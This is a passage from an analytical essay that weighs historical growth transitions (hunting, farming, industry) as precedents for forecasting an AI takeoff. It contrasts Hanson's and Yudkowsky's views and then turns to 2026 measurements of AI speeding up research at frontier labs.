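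His other test compared the speed-ups brought by humans, farming and industry. As he read the theory, the arrival of humans should have brought a much larger speed-up than the other two. But he estimated similar speed-ups of about 150-fold for humans, 250-fold for farming and 145-fold for industry. The test depends most on the figure for humans, which is the least reliable of the three because it relies on the doubtful comparison with animal brains.

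Yudkowsky's preferred measure gives a very different answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he estimates how long natural selection takes to spread one useful mutation through a population. With N members and an advantage of s, the number of generations is roughly

2 × ln(N) / s

A mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 15,000 years if a generation lasts 20 years. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. By this measure, human thought is millions of times faster than evolution. But the programmer also has writing, science and computers, so the comparison includes the effects of every human transition and doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the first.

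Hanson also doubted that writing and scientific thinking caused the faster growth, as Yudkowsky seemed to propose. He argued that few early farmers could write, that what they wrote did little for farming, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky agreed that farming came first and led to writing, but this doesn't explain why farming populations began to grow faster thousands of years before anyone wrote. Writing may still have sped up the growth of knowledge, which interests Yudkowsky more than population growth does.

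Yudkowsky's wider reply was that Hanson had read too much into the essay. In a later post in the book of their debate, he called it virtuous to look for testable predictions but said he had not thought of deriving any, partly because the subject seemed much more complicated. Biologists had long struggled to define progress in evolution. The biologist George Williams had pointed out that the "simple" liver fluke passes through a series of forms, in snails, on grass and in sheep, so it is hard even to rank animals by complexity. Yudkowsky also recalled a dispute over the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared. Some biologists saw a burst of evolutionary creativity. Others replied that the groups differed little at first, and that the event looks dramatic only because of what their descendants became.

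These are good reasons to distrust Hanson's fossil test. They make it equally hard to use the fossil record in support of Yudkowsky's theory.

### When the economy is large enough

Hanson's own explanation, in his paper on growth modes, is simpler. He suggests that a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. People could settle as farmers only once they had learned to live off the plants and animals near one place. He guesses that industry needed networks of specialists who shared knowledge scientifically, and that smaller economies could not support such networks.

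He also describes a version that includes chance, in which the number of attempts to find a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. If the economy doubles at a steady rate, about half of the attempts in an era happen during the latest doubling, so the transition tends to come when the economy is near a particular size. If the odds per attempt stay the same throughout an era, half of all transitions will fall within a range of about 2.3 doublings.

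This version is easier to test if we assume that the odds also stay the same from one era to the next. A faster-growing economy spends less time at each size, so it has to grow larger before it has made as many attempts. Farming output doubled 246 times as fast as hunting output, so it should have grown about 246-fold, or 7.9 doublings, before the next transition. Hanson estimates that it went through 7.6. But industrial output, which has doubled about every 15 years, should have needed only about six doublings, and it has gone through ten. By this reckoning, industry has already had roughly 17 times as many attempts as farming should have needed.

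Counting people instead of output removes most of the excess, because population has grown far less than output since 1750. But being able to choose the measure this way shows how much freedom the model allows. Hanson doesn't say what size is required, and nobody used his idea to predict farming or industry in advance.

Hanson does offer some evidence from outside the output figures. If a new mode starts small inside the old economy, something should have been growing at the new rate before the economy as a whole did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. That fits the idea that scientific networks drove industry. But Hanson calls this evidence weak, and other measures of science grew at different rates. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers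 every 10. With several measures to choose from, it is easy to find one that matches a doubling time somewhere between 6 and 15 years.

The total size of the world economy cannot explain why farming began separately in different regions, since people on one continent gained nothing from a large population on another. If scale were the cause, each region would have had to reach the required density or knowledge on its own, and at nearly the same time. A change in climate could explain the timing more easily, but economic scale would then explain less.

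### Changing the accidents of history

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a test for forecasts that extend a trend without explaining it. His *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012) uses imaginary histories that fit what we know about how the world works. In these histories, either the past events that a forecast relies on are different but the real outcome still happens, or those events are the same but the outcome is different. If either kind of history is easy to construct, the forecast probably depends on a coincidence.

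Someone might claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. An asteroid hitting the English Channel in 1600 would have ruined this prediction without changing Luther's date. If a similar protest had happened in 1217 and the Church had easily suppressed it, the predicted date would be three centuries earlier, although later history might have gone much as it did.

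Armstrong tested Hanson's forecast against both kinds of change. A worse climate could have kept people hunting for much longer. Very nutritious crops and hundreds of species suitable for domestication, instead of the actual 30 to 40, could have brought farming sooner. Ancient Greece might have industrialized. None of these changes has an obvious connection with how long people would take to build an AI or a software copy of a human brain, which Hanson considers the most likely causes of the next transition. Armstrong also imagined that humans had descended from a hibernating species whose brains were easy to preserve and slice. Engineers might then have copied brains in the 1960s or 1970s, and no one could have predicted it from the record of growth.

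Kurzweil's law has the same problem. A slightly worse volcanic eruption about 74,000 years ago could have wiped out humanity and ended the trend. But the law covers the whole history of life, including many asteroid impacts and other disasters, so it should hold despite one more.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was much harder to stop with a hypothetical change to history. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, that nobody had discovered the usual way of printing circuits, or that people had found fewer uses for computers. None of these would clearly have stopped the trend, which had already continued through changes of technology, economic crises and large shifts in what people used computers for.

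One commenter calculated that a Greek industrial revolution would have cut the time between farming and industry from about 12,000 years to 10,000, and guessed that this would move Hanson's forecast by only a decade. Hanson's method measures eras in doublings, and 2,000 years is about 2.2 doublings of a farming economy. In Erdil's model of how eras end, shortening the farming era by that much raises the chance of a transition within the next two doublings only from 14 to 15 percent. The commenter was therefore right that the forecast's timing would barely change, though this is partly because the forecast is so vague.

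The forecast of speed is less stable, and one change to the plants available to farmers would remove most of its precision. Suppose better crops had made the farming economy double twice as fast. The speed-up into farming would have been one halving larger, and the speed-up into industry one halving smaller. The three past speed-ups would be 7.3, 8.9 and 6.2 halvings instead of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2. The 95 percent range for the new doubling time would then be about three hours to nearly four years, instead of three and a half days to seven weeks.

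The same commenter thought the test was only counting cases. The story about Luther has one, Hanson's forecast has four, and Moore's law had been through about 25 doublings. Armstrong answered that Hanson and Kurzweil use even more data, since their models include the recent growth of computing. But Hanson's forecast depends on examples of transitions, and more data from within one era doesn't add any. The commenter seems largely right, though 25 doublings in one industry are not 25 independent cases either. Chipmakers used Moore's law as a target when planning their research, which would help keep progress regular.

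Another reader complained that Armstrong had used asteroids as an objection to Kurzweil but had been less strict with Moore's law. Armstrong replied that he had used only the kinds of events that each model already covered. Economic crises were a fair test of Moore's law, and the trend had continued through them. He thought a worldwide communist takeover might have ended the trend, because communist countries seemed to have had no such trend.

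The hardest problem is deciding which imaginary histories are realistic. The Greeks knew the principle of the steam turbine, but one commenter argued that they could not have built useful engines, because iron was expensive and brittle, nobody could make safe pressure vessels, and animals were cheaper to run than engines until coal mining spread. If most inventions appear soon after they become possible and worthwhile, chance matters less than Armstrong assumed, and something like Hanson's scale threshold becomes more plausible. Armstrong accepted that his test was informal and subjective, but he thought it was useful because defenders of a trend would have to say what they thought was causing it.

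### Would the trend survive a change in its cause?

A trend that has held through many accidents can still break when its cause changes. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same rate even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this was backward, because engineers produce Moore's law, so faster engineers should speed it up.

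Yudkowsky illustrated this with a deliberately naive calculation. He imagined that human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the engineers themselves start running on computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe the numbers, but he thought the direction was right.

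The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the US Federal Reserve allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship changed. Lucas concluded that economists should model the behavior behind a pattern before relying on the pattern under a new policy. Yudkowsky applies this to Hanson's eras, arguing that people with essentially the same brains produced the farming and industrial economies, so the growth rates of those economies may be a poor guide to one in which the minds doing the research can themselves be improved.

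This is a strong reason to doubt that the old pattern will continue, but it doesn't provide a new pattern. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Hanson replied that new theories are far too easy to invent. He wanted people to test them on familiar subjects, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying them to the distant future.

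Yudkowsky's 2013 paper does look at more familiar subjects. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to improve steadily. Human brains, by contrast, are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but achieve far more than four times as much, although better design probably explains most of the difference. He concluded that no single growth rule covers all these cases, which counts against any simple law of accelerating optimization. He proposed building formal models and checking them against many such facts at once, which would be a real test, but he presented this as an open problem.

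So neither his account of meta-level changes nor Hanson's scale threshold has passed a clear test on data other than the cases that suggested it. Hanson's journal figures come closest, but he chose them after he knew how fast industry had grown. Kremer's population model has done better. It correctly predicted how isolated regions would rank in technology, though it misranked some of their population densities. But it describes a gradual acceleration as populations grow, so its success doesn't support the idea of separate jumps of a regular size.

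## How much weight should these precedents get in forecasts of an AI takeoff?

A forecast of an AI takeoff involves at least five questions: whether a much faster era is possible, when it would begin, how much faster it would be, how abruptly it would start, and how concentrated its gains would be. The past transitions help a good deal with the first question and much less with the others.

| Question | What the precedents offer | What could answer it better |
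|---|---|---|
| Is a much faster era possible? | Strong support: growth has risen enormously before | Whether AI can replace human researchers and workers |
| When would it begin? | Very little: Erdil's 95 percent range runs from 7 to 2,800 years | Trends in how much research AI does |
| How much faster would it be? | A guess of about a hundredfold, with a huge error | Returns to research, and physical limits |
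| How abruptly would it start? | Two human cases that disagree | Whether AI research is already speeding up |
| How concentrated would the gains be? | A few cases in which nobody measured the leaders' gains | How far ahead the leading developers are, and how easily others copy them |

Even Hanson did not use his list of past transitions to predict when AI would arrive. His 2008 post says that another transition would be substantially overdue within a century. But according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. The two views are compatible because he thought software copies of human brains might bring the next era first, so a forecast of another transition is not necessarily a forecast of AI.

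Hanson expected the change to take a few years at most. In his fitted curves, the shift to farming took about 2,400 years, or about 1 percent of a doubling time in the hunting era. The shift to industry took about 430 years, or about 47 percent of a doubling time in the farming era. The same fractions of today's 23-year doubling time are three months and eleven years. Hanson's estimate lies between them, but a government would prepare very differently for a three-month change than for an eleven-year one.

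He also has a much larger set of cases to draw on. In the AI Impacts conversation, he says that most innovation comes from many small improvements and a few bigger ones, and that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't "lumpy" in any field. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve in small steps, but a weaker reason to expect its effects to arrive gradually, because the transitions on his own list are the rare exceptions.

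### Very fast growth without a single winner

Hanson uses the same transitions to predict both extremely fast growth and only moderate inequality, with no single AI taking over the world. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggests three reasons the advantage of going first has shrunk with each transition.

Fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. At 25 years per generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations in the hunting era, 36 in the farming era and only about one today. If the first group to make an innovation stays ahead for half a doubling before others find something similar, the first hunters' descendants would have had 4,500 generations to replace everyone else's, and the first farmers' descendants only 18.

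Another is that people have become better at sharing information. When a useful mutation appears in one species, other species usually can't copy it, so it spreads only as its carriers multiply and displace their competitors. Neighbors can copy a farming method or a machine, so it can spread without the inventors' descendants displacing other people.

Hanson's remaining reason is that economies have come to depend on one another. Britain's industry needed suppliers and customers elsewhere in Western Europe, so the whole region gained too. A more tightly connected world economy should spread the gains even more widely.

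All three trends could reverse with AI. Hanson acknowledged that the first depends on how long a generation lasts. If an AI system could copy itself in an hour, an economic doubling time of two weeks would contain 336 generations, far more than in the farming era. If a generation instead means developing a better model, and that takes months, the same two weeks would contain less than one. We can't tell from the precedents which kind of generation matters.

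Commenters on Overcoming Bias challenged the other two trends. One pointed out that rivals could easily see how farms and factories worked, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. Another, Steven, wrote that the benefits of sharing information and depending on others don't matter to an AI in a basement that needs neither. A third worried about countries that reject AI out of fear. Losing a generation that way would hardly have mattered when farming spread, but it could leave a country hopelessly behind if the economy doubled every few weeks.

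METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence about secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. At least one leading company therefore thinks it has knowledge that its rivals lack and would like to copy.

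Other evidence suggests that rivals may be able to catch up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A LessWrong user worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this could undermine international agreements that depend on monitoring the largest computers. If a strong model needs less computing power than people had assumed, more groups could build one after learning the right methods. A commenter there replied that the statement covers most of the models, so the very strongest may have used more.

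One of Hanson's readers estimated that, without further information, Hanson had a three in four chance of being right. The reader listed four routes to superintelligence: enhancing human brains, copying brains into software, AI that improves itself slowly, and AI that improves itself fast. Only the last seemed not to fit the old pattern. This estimate treats all four routes as equally likely, so a forecaster who thinks fast self-improvement is the most likely route would give Hanson a lower chance.

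The lessons of the historical cases also depend on whose gains we compare. Hanson notes that Western Europe gained a good deal relative to the rest of the world, even though Britain gained little relative to Western Europe. Carvalho, an economist at the University of Oxford, considers colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for AI. He expects inequality greater than anything people have experienced unless governments act, for example through competition policy. Hanson's argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that one developer will leave all the others far behind, but much less reason to think that people outside the leading group will do well.

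### From prior odds to a forecast

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much a forecast can be affected by how the cases are chosen. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25 percent probability, that history follows a law of acceleration that will continue. The forecaster then updates by multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

If the forecaster forgets that only speed-ups could get onto the list, the rising order of five eras looks like a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 120. Treating this as a likelihood ratio of 120 gives odds of 120 to 3, or about 98 percent. But the list would rise whether or not the law holds, so the order has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. Observers also had to find the early transitions in their own past. Suppose that what remains, mainly the shortening of the eras, has a ratio between 2 and 5:

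| Likelihood ratio | Odds after updating | Probability of a continuing law |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (ignoring selection) | 120 to 3 | 98% |
| 5 | 5 to 3 | 63% |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 1 (no evidence left) | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The prior odds and the range from 2 to 5 are judgments, and other reasonable people would choose different ones. Even so, someone who has corrected for selection should no longer be nearly certain that there is a law of acceleration. Such a law would also be of little help in predicting whether the next era comes in 2030 or 2130.

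Suppose that two forecasters accept these figures and put the chance of a much faster era at 40 and 63 percent. They then see direct evidence about AI that is 20 times as likely if such an era is coming as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 93 and 97 percent. If the evidence has the same strength in the other direction, they fall to 3 and 8 percent. Either way, a gap of 23 percentage points shrinks to about 5, and their disagreement about ancient history hardly matters. (Strictly, such evidence supports the faster era and not the law, since AI could transform growth even if farming and industry had nothing in common.)

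Direct evidence can also make a precedent redundant. Car insurers use a driver's age as a rough guide to how people drive, but an insurer with a record of every trip would have little further use for age. Steven made this point against Hanson in 2008, calling the old trends weak evidence that would add nothing once we had more specific knowledge. The growth of farming economies may hint at how AI will affect research, but it would add little to a good measurement of that effect.

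Hanson warned that people always find reasons why their own case is an exception, as did investors who thought the old rules no longer applied to Internet companies. Errors build up quickly in detailed stories about the future, so these stories can describe AI closely and still be worthless as evidence. His warning applies well to them but less to measurements, of which there were hardly any in 2008.

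### How forecasters have used the long record

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) shows how a forecaster can give history a limited role. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50 percent chance that by 2050 AI would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and an 80 percent chance by 2100. Davidson asked whether economic history gave a strong reason to think those estimates were too high.

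Two long-run trends give conflicting forecasts of economic growth. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which suggests that it will keep doing so. World output over the last 10,000 years suggests that growth will accelerate. Its growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Simply extending that pattern would give 30 percent within a few decades.

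Davidson gave both trends some weight. He trusted the recent one more for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gave the longer one more weight for more distant forecasts. Based on those trends alone, he would not have ruled out growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 or confidently expected it. After considering economic theory and a long list of objections, he called such growth "plausible but far from certain". He also thought it quite plausible that growth would stagnate as populations stopped growing.

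The experts in the best survey he could find were much more confident. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. The survey included growth rates since 1900 but nothing about the longer acceleration, and it had no questions about extreme outcomes.

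Karnofsky also uses the long record mainly to answer the objection that transformative AI this century would break a pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it needs exceptionally strong evidence. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, he replies that growth has not been constant in the long run, whether it accelerated smoothly or moved through separate modes. His positive argument relies on economic theory instead of the historical data. Most mainstream growth models predict explosive growth if machines can do all research and production.

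Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu relied even less on historical precedent in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They asked how quickly a workforce of AIs could expand, and whether regulation or physical bottlenecks would hold it back. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but didn't think high confidence in it was warranted.

### Measuring AI research directly

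By 2026, forecasters had much more direct evidence than these precedents. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic reached that figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Because the ratings come from the same family of models that did the work, the six-month jump from under 1 percent matters more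 than the exact August figure.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. METR estimated the speedup using an index that combines many benchmark scores. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the result: since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

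The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A doubling of the pace therefore doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, although METR had internal evidence that it could not publish.

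### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates their speedup by working backward from METR's result. Progress comes from larger computers as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have become perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic research requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate of the speedup to about tenfold.

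Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times. Other methods give lower estimates. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. His figure is a minimum for an earlier period, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's, but such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

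Anthropic may also have bought more computing power for experiments, because faster researchers can make use of more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor contributes 55 percent of the combined effect, measured in logarithms. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives roughly 44 percent. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The cause matters for a forecast because a company can't keep multiplying its spending on computers as easily as it can copy software.

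Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extends a single observed doubling of the pace at one company. That evidence is much more relevant to an AI takeoff than farming is, but extrapolating from one case has the same weakness as extrapolating from the growth eras.

### When does faster research feed on itself?

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how efficiently it uses a given amount of computing power, and let I be the amount of research effort. A simple model is

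growth rate of S = c × I^λ / S^β

Here c is a constant, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly further improvements get harder. If software and effort both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so software must grow λ/β times as fast as effort. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research, and can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs.

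Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Effort then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement makes the next one come faster, while an r below 1 means progress slows down. Apart from the random shocks and decay, this is the equation that Roodman fitted to 12,000 years of world output, with λ − β in place of his exponent B. Forecasters therefore still use the theory behind the long-run growth models, but they now try to estimate its key number from AI research instead of ancient populations.

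The value of r is hard to estimate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2026) examines one source of error. Some new algorithms help only when a company trains a larger model, so a company that can't get more computers would lose part of the benefit. In his hypothetical example, new methods look 3.3 times as efficient in a larger training run, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the old size. That would lower the estimate of r by about a quarter, which could change the conclusion if r is close to 1. He guesses that the real effect is small and asks AI companies to publish the data needed to check.

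Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. This is the part of progress that AI researchers could speed up without waiting for new chip factories. But he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage of it could slow down even very fast researchers.

None of these calculations uses the speed-ups from farming or industry as an input. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doesn't rely on them either when he explains, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), why he changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year, he thought it was probably most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. Besides the results from METR and Anthropic, he cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest AI users among its researchers went from using about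 $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 within one summer.

Patel uses a recent precedent. In mathematics, AI went from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems within about two years, and he expects something similar in AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence of AI asking profound new mathematical questions. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work. Mathematics is much more like AI research than farming is, but experiments on large models are slower and more expensive than checking a proof.

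Experts with direct evidence can still be wrong by a wide margin within a single year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026.

### From research to the economy

A takeoff in AI ability is different from a takeoff in economic growth, and the measurements so far concern AI ability. World output was expected to grow by only 3.1 percent in 2026, the same year that METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

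In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, we could not predict when the economy will speed up even from an accurate estimate of r.

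Older technologies offer some support for this view, since most famous inventions barely changed the growth rate. AI could be an exception if it replaces the people who would otherwise have to adapt to it. Forecasters will learn more about whether it is an exception from how quickly businesses hand whole jobs over to AI than from benchmarks or the history of farming.

### Why the weight should not be zero

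The precedents are still useful against forecasters who assume growth rates can't change. Davidson found that the answers in the expert survey fitted a normal distribution, which would put the chance of explosive growth far below 1 percent. Such a distribution is reasonable for someone who has seen only the 20th century, but one fitted to farming economies would have predicted the industrial era very badly.

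Even a small weight on the older record makes a large difference. Suppose a forecaster puts 95 percent weight on a model in which a new era is practically impossible, and 5 percent on Erdil's model, which gives a 14 percent chance of one within about 40 years. The combined probability is 0.7 percent. If direct evidence then favors a new era by 100 to 1, the probability rises to 41 percent. A forecaster who started at one in a billion would reach only one in ten million on the same evidence.

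The result is sensitive to that small weight. If the forecaster had given Erdil's model a weight of 1 percent instead of 5, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only 12 percent.
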